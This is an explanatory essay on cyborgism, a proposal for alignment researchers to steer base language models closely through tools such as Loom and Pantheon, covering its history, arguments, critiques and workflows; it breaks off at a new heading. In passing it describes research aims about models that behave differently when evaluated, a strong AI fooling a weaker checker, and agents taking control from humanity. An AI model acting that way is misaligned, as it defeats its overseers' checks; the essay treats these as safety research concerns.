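# Cyborgism: close human-AI collaboration as a route to AI safety, and its costs and risks for the human

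## What cyborgism is and where it came from

Cyborgism is a proposal for how AI safety researchers should use language models. Its advocates want researchers to think with a model so closely that the two work as one system, while the person alone decides where the thinking goes. Nicholas Kees and janus (a pseudonym) set out the proposal in *Cyborgism*, published in February 2023 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites that host much of the discussion of AI safety. A "cyborg" in this sense is a person using a language model at a keyboard, without an implant.

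### Models, simulators and agents

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token (roughly a word or part of a word). This probability is written $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$, where $x_1$ to $x_t$ are the tokens so far. To produce text, the software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "Once upon a", the next token will nearly always be "time", but many different tokens could follow "Once upon a time".

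A base model has been trained only on this prediction task. Given the line "At what temperature does water boil?", it may produce the answer, but it may just as well produce question two of a school quiz, because many documents that open with a question continue that way. A tuned model is a base model that a developer has trained further, often on people's ratings of its output, so that it behaves as an assistant. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes an early case, InstructGPT, which the company made from its base model GPT-3 using about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2 per cent of the computing used for GPT-3's original training. Customers on average preferred the tuned version, but some found it significantly less creative, which OpenAI had not noticed from public benchmarks.

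In a 2022 post, janus used the word "simulator" for the kind of system a base model is. A simulator predicts how a situation will develop, software samples from the prediction and adds the sample to the situation, and the cycle repeats. Given the opening of a courtroom transcript, a simulator will write the prosecutor's lines as readily as the defendant's, without aiming for a particular verdict. An agent, by contrast, is an AI system that people can usefully describe as having a goal and choosing its actions to reach it, with little human help. A modest example is a program instructed to cut a building's heating bill that tries out settings for a month and keeps whatever works.

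Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, such as devising a test of whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, for instance by finding a training method that keeps a model on task for longer. Kees and janus distinguish the two by asking whether a piece of work shortens the time left to solve alignment, though they concede that this is often hard to predict.

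### The proposal of February 2023

The post was a reply to OpenAI's plan for alignment, which Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu had published in August 2022. The last stage of the plan was to train AI systems to do alignment research. The three believed that judging such research is much easier than producing it, so human researchers would spend more and more of their effort reviewing what the systems produced. OpenAI hoped eventually to hand over almost all of the mental labour. Kees and janus observed that the plan had drawn many objections but no strong alternative that also used AI to speed up the work while taking the risks seriously. They offered cyborgism as another possible strategy and said it was no cure-all. The name came from Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an alignment research company where several people had helped to develop the ideas.

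The plan in the post is to build human-in-the-loop systems (in which a person takes part throughout the process) that "empower human agency rather than outsource it", and to use them to speed up alignment research more than capabilities research. Kees and janus think that, unless people coordinate to prevent it, powerful autonomous agents will eventually take control of the long-term future away from humanity. They therefore want to get as much useful thinking as possible out of language models before that happens, without bringing it closer.

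On this account, whether someone is a cyborg depends on who does the steering. Kees and janus describe thought as a journey made of many small movements. Most follow from habit, association and knowledge, and only some come from a preference for one outcome over another. A single preferred movement achieves little, but an agent becomes powerful because its preferences keep nudging the journey at the points that matter, and the nudges add up. A simulator makes many structured movements, but no lasting preference coordinates them. In a cyborg, the person and the model both contribute movements, and only the person's preferences coordinate the whole. This condition is stricter than requiring the person to be the more powerful partner or to have the right to stop the AI. If the AI has preferences of its own that bend the route even slightly, the arrangement is no longer a cyborg, whoever is nominally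 in charge.

The practical programme was to design more tools like Loom, an interface that shows a model's possible continuations as a branching tree, and to train alignment researchers to use them until they had a working feel for how a base model behaves. The post also sketches some longer-term ideas, which it labels extremely speculative: models that developers tune to match one user's habits of thought, groups of people who share those personal models with each other, and, in the only proposal that involves the user's body, prompts that draw on brain recordings or eye tracking as well as text.

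### The older cyborg, and the older partnership

In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) proposed the word "cyborg" for an astronaut fitted with devices that extend the body's own self-regulation without conscious attention. They compared taking an earthly atmosphere into space to a fish carrying a little water with it in order to live on land, and thought it would be more logical to alter the man. For example, a sensor might read blood pressure and compare it with a reference value, and the difference would control how much of a drug an implanted capsule releases. (Experimenters had already implanted such capsules in rats.) They wrote that an astronaut who has to keep checking and adjusting things merely to stay alive "becomes a slave to the machine", while automatic regulation leaves him free to explore and think. The cyborgism of 2023 also aims to keep the thinking human, but its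 machine takes part in the thought instead of running below awareness. Its critics fear that it will change the human, which was the whole idea in 1960. Clynes and Kline did face an early version of that fear. People in a psychotic episode often deny that anything is wrong with them, so they wanted a crewmate or someone on earth to be able to trigger the astronaut's medication.

The idea of thinking in partnership with a computer has a separate origin. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) drew on a log of his own working hours from 1957, which showed that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time had gone on preparing to think: looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form. He proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work between decisions.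 He accepted that machines alone would eventually do the thinking, and guessed that the partnership might be productive for ten years, fifteen or five hundred. Two years later, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) treated a person and their language, tools, methods and training as a single system. He attributed the amplified intelligence to that system, not to any increase in the person's native intelligence. He also tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing with it was slower, less precise and more tiring. He argued that a civilisation with no better pencil would have developed different concepts as well as produced fewer documents. He found hope in the idea that tools reshape the people who use them, because someone could design better tools.

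### One research task, done five ways

The LessWrong moderator who selected the post for the site's curated list complained that people talk about using AI to help solve alignment as if it were one strategy, when it is several that look very different. To see the differences, suppose a researcher wants a test that would show whether a model behaves worse in ordinary use than when it is being evaluated.

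She could put the question to an oracle, an AI that answers questions and then waits for the next one. When she asks for the best test, it gives her a design but doesn't show her the other designs it considered and rejected.

A genie is an AI that carries out orders. A user might tell it to write a test, run it on a particular model and send her the scores. She chooses the task, and the genie does all the work of producing the scores, then waits for her next instruction.

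A researcher acting as a supervisor gives an agent the whole problem and comes back later. The agent picks the hypotheses, builds and runs several tests, discards the failures and drafts a report, which the researcher reads and then approves or sends back. In OpenAI's plan, human researchers would have this role.

A "centaur" divides the labour between human and machine according to what each does well. The researcher decides what should count as examination and what result would settle the matter, and the machine writes five hundred test scenarios, runs them and tabulates the outcome. Licklider proposed a similar division, in which the human supplies the hypotheses and the final judgement and the machine does the testing and plotting, although he also expected their contributions to blend in many operations until they could not be neatly separated.

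The cyborg's afternoon looks odder. She opens a document containing half a page of her notes and has a base model continue it in six different ways. Five of the continuations are dull or confused. The sixth turns into a story about a factory where the workers always seem to know when the inspector is coming. She deletes the five, adds half a sentence asking what gives the inspector away, and generates again. An hour later she has a list of cues a model might use to distinguish an examination from ordinary use, and a test that removes them one at a time. The model wrote most of the words, but she chose the direction at every step and could retrace each choice.

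Kees and janus group oracles and genies with agents. A good oracle has to break a question into parts, reason through many steps and keep up with current facts, and a good agent needs the same abilities. On this view, an oracle is close to an agent whose communication with the outside is tightly restricted, and work on better oracles is also work towards agents. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, 2023), an introduction for newcomers written with Kees and another forum author, Jozdien, likewise distinguishes the cyborg from a human who consults an oracle, because the oracle may have some of the features of an agent. Somebody who types questions into a tuned chat assistant is working with something like an oracle, and so does not count as a cyborg in the strict sense of the 2023 post, even if they do it for many hours a day.

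### The programme since 2023, and the dispute it left

In 2023, cyborgism was an organised research topic. *The Compleat Cybornaut* records that participants worked on it in that year's AI Safety Camp, which gathers volunteer teams around research projects, and SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. The Alignment Forum's *Cyborgism* sequence collects the original post and five later ones, all by a handful of people, with titles such as *Collective Identity*, *Philosophical Cyborg* and *Conversationism*. After that, people used the label more loosely. LessWrong's *Cyborgism* tag page is still a stub, and the posts under it range from interface design and the psychology of language models to whole brain emulation. Yearly surveys of technical AI safety work continued to link to the original post in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

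Kees, who now goes by Nicholas Kees Dupuis, published another piece under the cyborgism label, *Pantheon Interface*, with Sofia Vanhanen in July 2024. The two have since founded Mosaic Labs, where, according to Dupuis's forum profile, they are developing Nexus, a discussion platform meant to improve how groups reason together. Nexus is closer to the post's passing remarks about several people thinking together than to its main focus on one person working with a base model. janus wrote in 2023 that their intensive work with GPT-3 had lasted only about six months, that stopping had largely been a mistake, and that they planned to resume soon.

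The post left a dispute with three positions. Kees and janus hold that the human should stay inside the thinking and do all the steering. OpenAI's plan is to delegate the work to AI systems and put the human effort into judging the results. A third group doubts that the human in a close collaboration stays in control at all, or stays the same person. One commenter on the post wrote that the most fundamental objection to becoming a cyborg is that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg they become part of. Dupuis agreed that the question was important and said that answering it was critical to building such systems successfully.

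One recurring worry is the inefficient cyborg, a human-AI pair that is slower or less accurate than the AI or the person alone. ukc10014 grants that the human becomes a bottleneck without good tools and habits, and readers of the original post made the same point using Amdahl's law from computer engineering. If a model can do a fraction $p$ of the work instantly, the whole job speeds up by a factor of at most $1/(1-p)$, because the human's share still takes as long as before. The limit is a factor of 2 if the model does half the work, and 10 if it does nine tenths. One of these readers said they would be very surprised if cyborgism sped up research by even 50 per cent.

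The second worry is about the altered cyborg, a person whose skills, beliefs or aims have changed through working with the AI. Readers of the post already disagreed about whether such a change is a loss. One said they had felt most fully themselves while intertwining their thoughts with a model's. Another recalled feeling no barrier between their thoughts and the generated text, and advised anyone who tried it to get enough sleep.

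## The case for keeping the human in charge of the thinking

The main argument of *Cyborgism* has four steps:

1. Autonomous agents are the kind of AI that could take control of the future away from people.
2. Turning a language model into a research assistant means supplying the parts it lacks to be an agent.
3. A model without goals can still do valuable thinking.
4. A person working closely with such a model can supply the goals.

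If all four are true, a person and a base model can do safety research together without anyone having to build a better agent. janus also argues that people who spend long hours working with a model learn how it behaves, so they can predict and oversee it better.

### Why not build a research assistant?

Kees and janus largely assume in the post that agents are dangerous, but they do argue that a researcher who lets an agent's preferences influence her work has no good way to check that they match her own, because those preferences are hidden in a neural network.

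The argument for the second premise, that a research assistant is an agent in the making, starts from four weaknesses of the GPT models of the time. First, they did not pursue a goal consistently. A small change early in a text could send the rest in a different direction, whereas an agent returns to its goal after a disturbance. Second, they became incoherent over long documents, partly because they could only take in a limited stretch of text, and partly because every token they produced became evidence about what should come next. After one wrong answer, for example, the text resembled the work of someone who gets things wrong, so further wrong answers became more likely. Third, they had no information about the present beyond what the prompt contained, not even the date. Fourth, their output varied too much for anyone to rely on it.

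As with oracles, the fixes that make a model a dependable assistant also help to make it an autonomous agent. Kees and janus argue that a model is a poor substitute for a human researcher before these fixes, and they expect a dangerous agent to be close after them. Safety researchers who wait for good assistants would therefore have only a short time to use them. Kees and janus compare the idea of an AI research assistant to the first motor cars, whose designers replaced the horse in a horse-drawn carriage with an engine.

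This premise is too broad, because some fixes make a model better informed without making it more of an agent. Kees and janus described OpenAI's tuning as fixing bugs for a company that has to avoid bad press, and thought alignment researchers could do without it. One reader objected that a model that produces "Men are doctors; women are nurses" unprompted has an inaccurate picture of the world, which a researcher should want fixed too. Kees and janus draw this distinction themselves elsewhere in the post, where they point out that a more accurate Wikipedia is more useful without being any more of an agent.

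The third premise has more support now than it had in 2023. In a 2026 account of how models acquire characters, which lists janus among its forerunners, Anthropic explains that developers still begin by training models on prediction alone because accurate prediction requires a model to learn rich patterns of thought. For example, predicting the rest of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution requires the ability to multiply if it is to be done well. Kees and janus offered a looser analogy with the brain, which they suggested is itself mostly a predictive model. People already generate many ideas and discard most of them, or imagine what an absent friend would say, and they could use language models in the same way. Kees and janus said they knew very little about neuroscience, however, and called the comparison with GPT the most tenuous part.

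### How selection turns faults into strengths

Each of the four weaknesses can be useful when a person chooses which text to keep. For example, if a small edit can greatly change what a model writes next, a person can easily send a line of thought in a new direction. An agent resists this because its preferences pull the text back toward its earlier course. Kees and janus noticed a mild form of this resistance in ChatGPT, which was hard to get to reason from unlikely assumptions or play any role other than the helpful assistant.

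The model's short memory helps a researcher who is stuck. If she has spent a month on a bad idea, she can't put it out of her mind, but she can delete it from the document, leave only the problem, and have the model start afresh. She can also save a stretch of text that led to good results and return to it later, which she can't do with a productive state of mind.

Because the model is only weakly tied to reality, it has no fixed character or situation and will continue a text in any voice and from any premise. janus used this to argue with simulated alignment researchers and to generate comment sections for draft posts before publishing them.

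Suppose a cautious model's suggestions score an average of 50 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5, and an erratic model's average 45, with a standard deviation of 15. A company that sells single answers to the public will prefer the cautious model, since its worst answers are much less bad. But if the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of ten independent suggestions will score about $\mu + 1.54\sigma$ on average. That is about 58 for the cautious model and 68 for the erratic one, so a user who draws ten and keeps the best should prefer the erratic model.

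This only works if the user can recognise the best option. A user who picks at random gets the averages, 50 and 45, and would have done better with the cautious model. OpenAI's plan to delegate research also depends on people judging well, but the cyborg judges a paragraph at a time instead of a finished project. A paragraph is quicker to check, but she often has to choose before she knows where it leads.

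Varied outputs also give the user some protection against made-up content. Alignment researcher Abram Demski discusses this in *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* (2026). A model's references on a topic should differ between attempts if it doesn't know which papers exist, and agree in meaning if it does. Further training can spoil this signal by making the model give the same answer every time, even when it is wrong. In the comments on the 2023 post, janus made the related remark that seeing many continuations side by side shows how arbitrary any one of them is.

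Selection is also the main evidence for the fourth premise. janus reported being able to steer a text anywhere without writing a word, by generating continuations and choosing among them. They also found that they could control only a limited amount at once, and that they got far more out than they put in. Both observations make sense because choosing one of $N$ continuations supplies at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information. A choice among sixteen supplies at most four bits, and a paragraph contains many more than that. The model fills in the rest, which is one reason some readers doubted that the person alone was steering.

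### What close use teaches the user

janus did not start working with GPT-3 in order to get research done. In the summer of 2020 the only public way to reach the model was AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, and janus spent hours a day there trying to understand what it could do. They later built their own tools and, over roughly six months of intensive use, formed the picture of language models as simulators.

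They give two main examples of things this taught them. The first is chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's reasoning by getting it to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In 2020, about two years before the technique became widely known, janus wrote about it and why it works. Other heavy users of GPT-3 had noticed it too. The second is mode collapse, in which a model's output loses its variety and repeats a few favoured responses. Demski describes a familiar case in which he asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for story ideas and kept getting the same five, even after he changed the prompt.

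janus concludes from this that cyborgs make the most powerful human overseers. They have detailed expectations of how a model will behave, so they notice when it does something else. janus expects the skill to carry over to stronger models, because it mostly doesn't depend on GPT-3's particular weaknesses.

The direct benefits were much smaller. janus admits that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because it was too weak and the research is hard. It did help with brainstorming and with drafting posts from outlines, and when a collaborator proposed an idea, janus would often answer that GPT-3 had already suggested it days or months before. But it was little use for formalizing ideas, and it contributed little to writing janus's best-known post.

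This is one person's account of their own work, without a comparison. Someone who had spent the same six months running controlled experiments on GPT-3 might have learned as much. The chain-of-thought observation is better evidence than a general sense of insight, because it came early and the wider field later confirmed it. But it is an awkward success for a programme that wants to avoid helping capabilities, because today's reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of steps before they answer, build on the same discovery.

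Close use can also teach people about tuned models. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), Demski describes long conversations with Claude about alignment problems. Whatever the problem, Claude tended to suggest Constitutional AI, Anthropic's own training technique, as the solution. Demski believes that Anthropic only meant Claude to know some basic facts about how it was made, and that its enthusiasm for the technique was accidental. A user with one question would probably have missed the pattern. The pattern is also an example of what Kees and janus feared, a model whose own bias nudges a researcher's thinking.

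A short trial can also make a tool seem better than it is. In the discussion under *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), Demski tells of a software developer who tried a tool that builds whole applications from a prompt and said it was like magic. Over the next few hours the developer grew steadily less excited, and finally decided that the tool had been optimised for the simple examples people try first.

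### What is left of the case now that the leading models are agents

Kees and janus wrote about base models, but companies have since added what those models lacked, and the leading commercial models of 2026 are tuned and work as agents. Varun Singh, who leads pre-training at the American developer Arcee AI, describes the change in his conference talk *The Base Model is Dead* (Singh, 2026). When OpenAI built GPT-3, he says, a model got most of its abilities from predicting text, and later training mainly taught it to converse. With OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well, became a source of new abilities in its own right.

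Developers now design base models to prepare for that stage. By Singh's figures, web text made up about 85 per cent of the training mix for GPT-3 but only 15 per cent for MAI-Thinking-1, a recent model, although the two recipes may define web text differently. He also found that the recipe for another model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, includes questions and answers of the kind that developers used to save for tuning. Some developers also add records of agents at work. He concludes that base models are changing from a general picture of human knowledge into a preparation for reasoning and acting.

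A model with "base" in its name may therefore no longer be the simulator described in the 2023 post. Many developers end pre-training with a phase called annealing, in which they lower the learning rate and often switch to selected data. For *Covenant-72B* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model, this phase covered about 14 billion of 1.1 trillion tokens and was partly meant to prepare the model for later tuning. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, rose from 62.5 to 67.1, while its scores on several simpler tests fell by less than a point. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* reports that developers typically add instruction data in the later phases of pre-training.

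Purer base models exist. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token, and the company also released an early version, TrueBase, trained on 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data and no annealing. The biology model described in *TheBioCollection* (2026) is built on a smaller system, Gravity-16B-A3B, chosen partly because its maker also offers a version from before annealing. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico, *How language models are trained* (2026), compares how the base and tuned versions of Ministral-3-8B respond to the same plea from someone overwhelmed by work. So anyone who wants to work in janus's way can still get a base model, though none of these is the base of a leading commercial system.

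Even a pure base model reflects its developers' choice of training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI in the training data affects how well the resulting model behaves. Most of the benefit of favourable text came from adding it in the last tenth of base training. A user who wants a neutral simulator therefore has to consider what text about AI the model was trained on.

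People who have tried base models disagree about their value. *Dream, Truth, & Good* (2025), another of Demski's posts, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that base models had so far been essential for getting useful writing work from language models, because tuned ones reliably wrote like a corporate press office. In *LLMs roleplay characters*, by contrast, a professional writer calls base models "not actually very useful", because the writer almost never has half an article and no strong opinion about how it should end. That complaint fits someone who takes the first continuation. A cyborg has strong opinions and throws most continuations away, but she may find none worth keeping. A commenter on Demski's 2024 post describes writing the opening of a paper they wanted to read and finding the model's continuation too poor to be interesting.

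The hope of not speeding up the development of agents is the part of the argument that has weakened most. It made sense not to give models the parts they needed to act as agents while they still lacked them. Companies have since added those parts for commercial reasons, and a safety researcher who uses an existing agent does little to speed up development further. Demski made a similar point in 2024, arguing that once a model is widely used, everyone is already exposed to its risks, so safety researchers can use it carefully without adding much to them. The old objection still applies to building better agents for safety work.

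The reasons that concern the research itself have held up better. A tuned model still has leanings that nobody can identify by inspecting its network, and it still tends to repeat itself. A researcher can work with one as janus worked with GPT-3, asking for many drafts, cutting most and editing the rest, but the drafts will vary less than GPT-3's did, and she can no longer be sure that the preferences in the system are all hers. Agents also now compete for the same work, which they hardly did in 2023.

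### Tools that help everyone

Kees and janus call dual use the weakest link in their plan. Any method that makes alignment researchers think better is likely to do the same for people who make AI more powerful. Whether that matters depends on which side gains more. Suppose that at today's pace safety needs $S$ more years of work and dangerous agents are $D$ years away, and that a new tool multiplies the speed of safety work by $a$ and of capabilities work by $b$. Safety is ready first if

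$$\frac{S}{a} < \frac{D}{b}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{a}{b} > \frac{S}{D}.$$

As an invented example, if safety research needed 12 more years and capabilities research needed 10 to produce agents, a tool that doubled the speed of both would cut these times to 6 and 5 years, and safety would still be late. A weaker tool that made safety research 50% faster and capabilities research 20% faster would cut them to 8 and about 8.3 years, and safety would be just in time. Speeding up both equally doesn't change which finishes first, and it may do harm, because laws and institutions don't speed up with the research and would have less time to prepare.

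A separate danger is that people will automate the steering of models. Kees and janus compare this to guiding a missile. Its designer can improve the shape and the aim, but wind limits its accuracy until the designer adds a computer that corrects the course in flight. This makes the missile far more useful, but it also moves a little of the goal-seeking into the machine. Kees and janus expect a similar, constant temptation to collect data on how people steer their models and then automate the steering.

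A cyborg who works through a tree of continuations leaves a record of every choice, including the text so far, the options on the screen, and the one she kept. This data would suit training a model very well, because companies already tune assistants on human preferences between outputs. Training a model on a few thousand hours of expert steering could teach it to make the same choices, which would produce an agent with research taste and remove the need for the expert.

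The cyborgist programme itself calls for collecting such records. The more speculative plans in the post include tuning models on data from people working as cyborgs, and janus wanted to train models on their own interaction data and feedback. Kees and janus warn in a footnote that such tuning could turn into ordinary capabilities research if done carelessly, but they do not say what doing it carefully would involve. They hope to find a rigorous definition of agency, so that the programme need not rely entirely on its members' good judgement about what they are building.

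Kees and janus's safeguards against spread rely mostly on secrecy. They suggest avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work without setup. If that isn't enough, they would keep important parts of the work closed and restrict access to new tools, and they say they must be willing to drop a line of research or end the project. Some of this happened, whether by design or not. In a 2023 comment, one person familiar with Loom described the open version as old and difficult to use, and said the newer ones were proprietary or not public. Kees and janus admit that the better these barriers work, the less the tools are likely to speed up alignment research, because the barriers also keep out most alignment researchers.

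They also hoped that a tool for wordy, philosophical thinking might help alignment research more than capabilities research, even if the tool were not kept secret. They described capabilities research as trial and error with quick feedback, and alignment research as wordier and more philosophical.

### Demski's proposal

Demski had the opposite experience a year later. When models wrote junk code for him, he could keep pointing out the faults until it worked. When he asked about technical safety work, he writes in *LLMs for Alignment Research*, "I just get garbage." By default, the replies were enthusiastic agreement that repeated his points. He found this odd because both tasks involve turning ordinary language into something formal, either a program or a set of axioms. The training data may have contained less mathematical philosophy than code, or the philosophy may be harder.

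He ran no systematic comparison and mostly used versions of Claude from before Claude 3. He also suggests another explanation, that language models help beginners more than experts, so he may only have discovered that he is a better safety researcher than programmer. In early 2025 he still found models useful only as a sounding board. When he asked them to prove something new, they gave proofs that looked right but assumed the conclusion in one step, and the better models' errors just took him longer to catch. Those models are now several generations old, but his worry about the balance between safety and capabilities research doesn't depend on them, since a model can become better at safety research and still help capabilities research more.

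Demski proposes that developers make it a safety goal for models to speed up safety research more than capabilities research. He wants to pair safety researchers with engineers who build tools for them. The researchers should have their own approach to alignment, beyond using AI to speed up alignment work. Otherwise, he argues, the plan has no content, because nobody has said what work the AI is supposed to speed up.

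The tools would let experts give more detailed feedback than a thumbs-up. A researcher would highlight a bad passage and choose or write a correction. The system would then propose a change to the written principles that guide the model, with examples of how the change would affect the model's behaviour elsewhere. The researcher would revise the change until the side effects looked acceptable.

This differs from cyborgism in accepting tuned models and seeking to tune them further, but it shares the aim of keeping people involved in the work. Demski compares a typical assistant to a nervous intern in the first week of a job. His brother once told Bing's chatbot that he was thinking of making a role-playing game, and it produced a long list of generic advice before he had explained his idea. A collaborator would have asked what kind of game he had in mind. Demski thinks companies prefer autonomous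 AI partly because it is easier to train and to imagine, and partly because the people who control budgets would like to press a button and receive the product. He is drawn to another notion of alignment, in which an aligned system increases what people can do for themselves, though he concedes that nobody has made this notion precise.

Readers doubted that Demski's approach would help only safety research. One asked whether people planning data centres wouldn't also like an AI that can collaborate on complex topics. Demski replied that feedback from safety researchers on safety problems improves a model for safety work in particular, but he agreed that teaching models to use proof software was more worrying. Another reader pointed out that if a collaborative model multiplies everyone's efforts equally, and more effort goes into capabilities, the result is a net loss. Demski shared this worry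 and said it was why he wanted the emphasis on safety research.

By 2025 Demski had moved some way towards working on capabilities directly. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* responds to a fear raised by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, that early AI systems will produce a convincing but wrong solution to alignment, and that a company will believe it and proceed. If that is the most likely route to disaster, Demski argues, safety researchers should help build models that favour valid arguments over persuasive ones and recognise gaps in their knowledge, even though capabilities researchers want the same thing. One commenter replied that work gains nothing if it brings both safety-relevant and dangerous abilities forward by a day. If better assistants were all that mattered, the commenter argued, alignment researchers could do nothing for six months and still have them. The commenter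 accepted that some improvements help safety without removing a main obstacle to dangerous AI, and said people should work on those.

In 2026 Demski returned to something closer to the original programme. He considers reinforcement learning more dangerous than statistical language modelling, and would like developers to improve language models as statistical models instead. A user could then ask for a news article dated 2030 and know that the model had extrapolated it from news articles, rather than from science fiction or whatever its trainers had rewarded. He claims only that such systems would be marginally safer, and acknowledges that the idea does not address several risks.

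## How a cyborg workflow runs, and what it asks of the user

janus built Loom because AI Dungeon made it slow to compare continuations. The game showed one at a time, and each retry took about 15 seconds. janus wanted to see several at once, to keep every branch automatically, and to edit the whole text as a single document. Before Loom existed they pasted the alternatives into linked documents and, when those multiplied too fast, into a diagram.

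### One session

Suppose a researcher wants ideas about how a strong AI might fool a weaker one that checks its work. She writes the opening of a retired auditor's memoir for the base model to continue: "I was fooled four times in thirty years. The first time, the books were perfect."

She then asks for five continuations of about a paragraph each. *Loom plugin for Obsidian* describes a version of Loom that runs inside a note-taking program, where this takes one keystroke. The plugin adds the new branches at the cursor, draws the tree in a side panel, and shows the full text of the alternatives together.

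In one continuation the auditor blames his drinking. Two are much the same story about a missing ledger, and another digresses to a wedding. In the fifth, the bookkeeper used to work for the auditor's own firm and knows which pages an auditor will sample. She chooses that one, cuts its last sentence, in which the auditor forgives the bookkeeper, and types "He never touched those pages. What he changed was". Then she generates five more continuations from there.

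Two of the new continuations interest her. In one, the bookkeeper hides the fraud on pages that nobody samples. In the other, he alters the rule for choosing the sample. She follows the hidden fraud for six paragraphs until the story starts repeating, then goes back to the fork and follows the altered rule. At the end she deletes the unproductive branches and writes down the ways of cheating that seem worth testing. The story isn't evidence, so she still has to work out what each of them would mean for an AI.

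### What the tree shows

A chat window shows only one of the many answers the model could have given. Loom keeps the rejected continuations next to the chosen one, so the researcher can see whether an idea turned up in four continuations out of five or in only one, and can return to the point where two continuations diverged.

*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes an early writing tool of this kind and gives two reasons why continuations differ. Events can unfold in different ways from the same situation, or the text can leave the situation itself unclear. If a story hasn't settled whether the hero's mentor is good or evil, the mentor will be good in some continuations and evil in others. Arguments can be ambiguous in the same way. If a researcher writes that a model "passes the honesty test", half of the continuations may describe an honest model,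 and the other half a model that has learned to pass tests. With a single continuation, she would have seen only one of these readings of her sentence.

The tree can also show where there were several plausible continuations, because Loom can shade each token by the probability the model gave it. When one token has a probability above 99 per cent, branching there mostly produces nonsense. Reynolds and McDonell therefore tried adaptive branching, in which the program draws different tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a token with probability 0.99 will almost always be the only branch. If the options have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the program needs at least three branches.

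All this gives the user a lot to manage. Story trees soon grew too large to explore one passage at a time, so Reynolds and McDonell added search, chapters and bookmarks. Three of their five test users reported a creative freedom they had not imagined before. But the pair found that when a tool makes generating text easy and editing it hard, people become passive and rely almost entirely on what the model writes. One reader of *Cyborgism* who tried Loom found it fun but sometimes frustrating, and asked for a video of an experienced user at work.

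### How much of the text comes from the person?

janus usually generated fewer than five continuations for each choice, though sometimes more than 100, and rarely let the model write more than a paragraph before choosing again. Their largest tree came to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300. They wrote little of it themselves, often just the first half of a sentence or a single word, partly because they liked to generate text in styles they found hard to write in.

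Since a choice among $N$ continuations supplies at most $\log_2 N$ bits, it is possible to estimate how much of such a branch comes from the person's choices. Assume that she always chooses among five equally likely continuations, makes five choices a page, and fills each page with 2,000 characters. Assume also that the text carries about one bit of information per character, a rough figure for how much of ordinary English a good predictor can't guess. Over 300 pages,

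$$\text{choices: } 300 \times 5 \times \log_2 5 \approx 3{,}500 \text{ bits}, \qquad \text{text: } 300 \times 2{,}000 \times 1 = 600{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

Her choices account for about 0.6 per cent of the information in the text, but that figure doesn't measure how much they influenced its direction. A verdict of guilty or not guilty is a single bit, and it matters more to the defendant than the fifty pages of reasons that follow. An early choice in Loom also affects everything after it, because the model continues from whatever she kept.

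However, the figure doesn't measure how much the user steers. A user who chose by rolling a die would add just as many bits without steering. The figure also leaves out the opening prompt, the edits, and the decisions to go back and try another branch.

Loom got its name from one of janus's generated stories, in which a character interrupted a fight to talk about something called "Loom Space". janus branched the story and had another character ask about it. One of the later branches produced an operating manual for a "Loom of Time", which described the kind of interface janus had been trying to imagine. janus had steered the story towards a revelation about their problem, but had not chosen the manual format or what the manual would contain.

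Selection is also a slow way to be specific, because each further bit doubles the number of continuations the user has to read. If the feature she wants appears in one out of a hundred continuations, she needs about a hundred tries on average. On the assumptions above, a particular phrase of 30 characters carries about 30 bits, so she would have to generate about a billion continuations to get those exact words, which she could type in a few seconds. This is why easy editing matters so much in a tool.

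With only five continuations per choice, she has to read five pages for every page she keeps, or 1,500 pages for a branch of 300. At about 330 words a page and 250 words a minute, that takes more than 30 hours, not counting time to think.

### Pantheon: the model comments and the person writes

Dupuis and Vanhanen took the opposite approach in 2024 with Pantheon, a tool meant to leave the user free to think. In *Pantheon Interface*, they call Loom "LLM-centered" because the user has to adapt to the model. A Pantheon user types her thoughts one at a time, as in a diary, without waiting for a reply. AI characters called daemons read what she has written so far and add questions or comments alongside it. The daemons can't see each other's comments or their own earlier ones. Dupuis and Vanhanen very roughly estimated the cost at a dollar per hour of continuous use.

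They had planned to run the daemons on base models, and they found prompts that produced interesting characters. But base models are very sensitive to changes in style, and the characters' replies became nonsense as soon as the input was a user's ordinary notes. The daemons therefore run on tuned models, and a base model only suggests what the user might write next.

Each of the default daemons generates a long list of possible comments and then picks one. The user sees only that one unless she clicks on it to see the rest. This saves her the reading that Loom requires, but the daemons often discard comments she would have kept. One user who read the lists thought many of the rejected questions were better than the final ones. This user had wanted obvious follow-up questions about their ideas, while the daemons selected surprising ones. One developer had noticed the same problem and explained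 that favouring surprise was a crude way to stop the daemons from repeating stock replies. The developers had also tried letting a program choose which daemon should speak, but it always favoured some over others, so they went back to choosing at random.

### A philosophical essay in 2023

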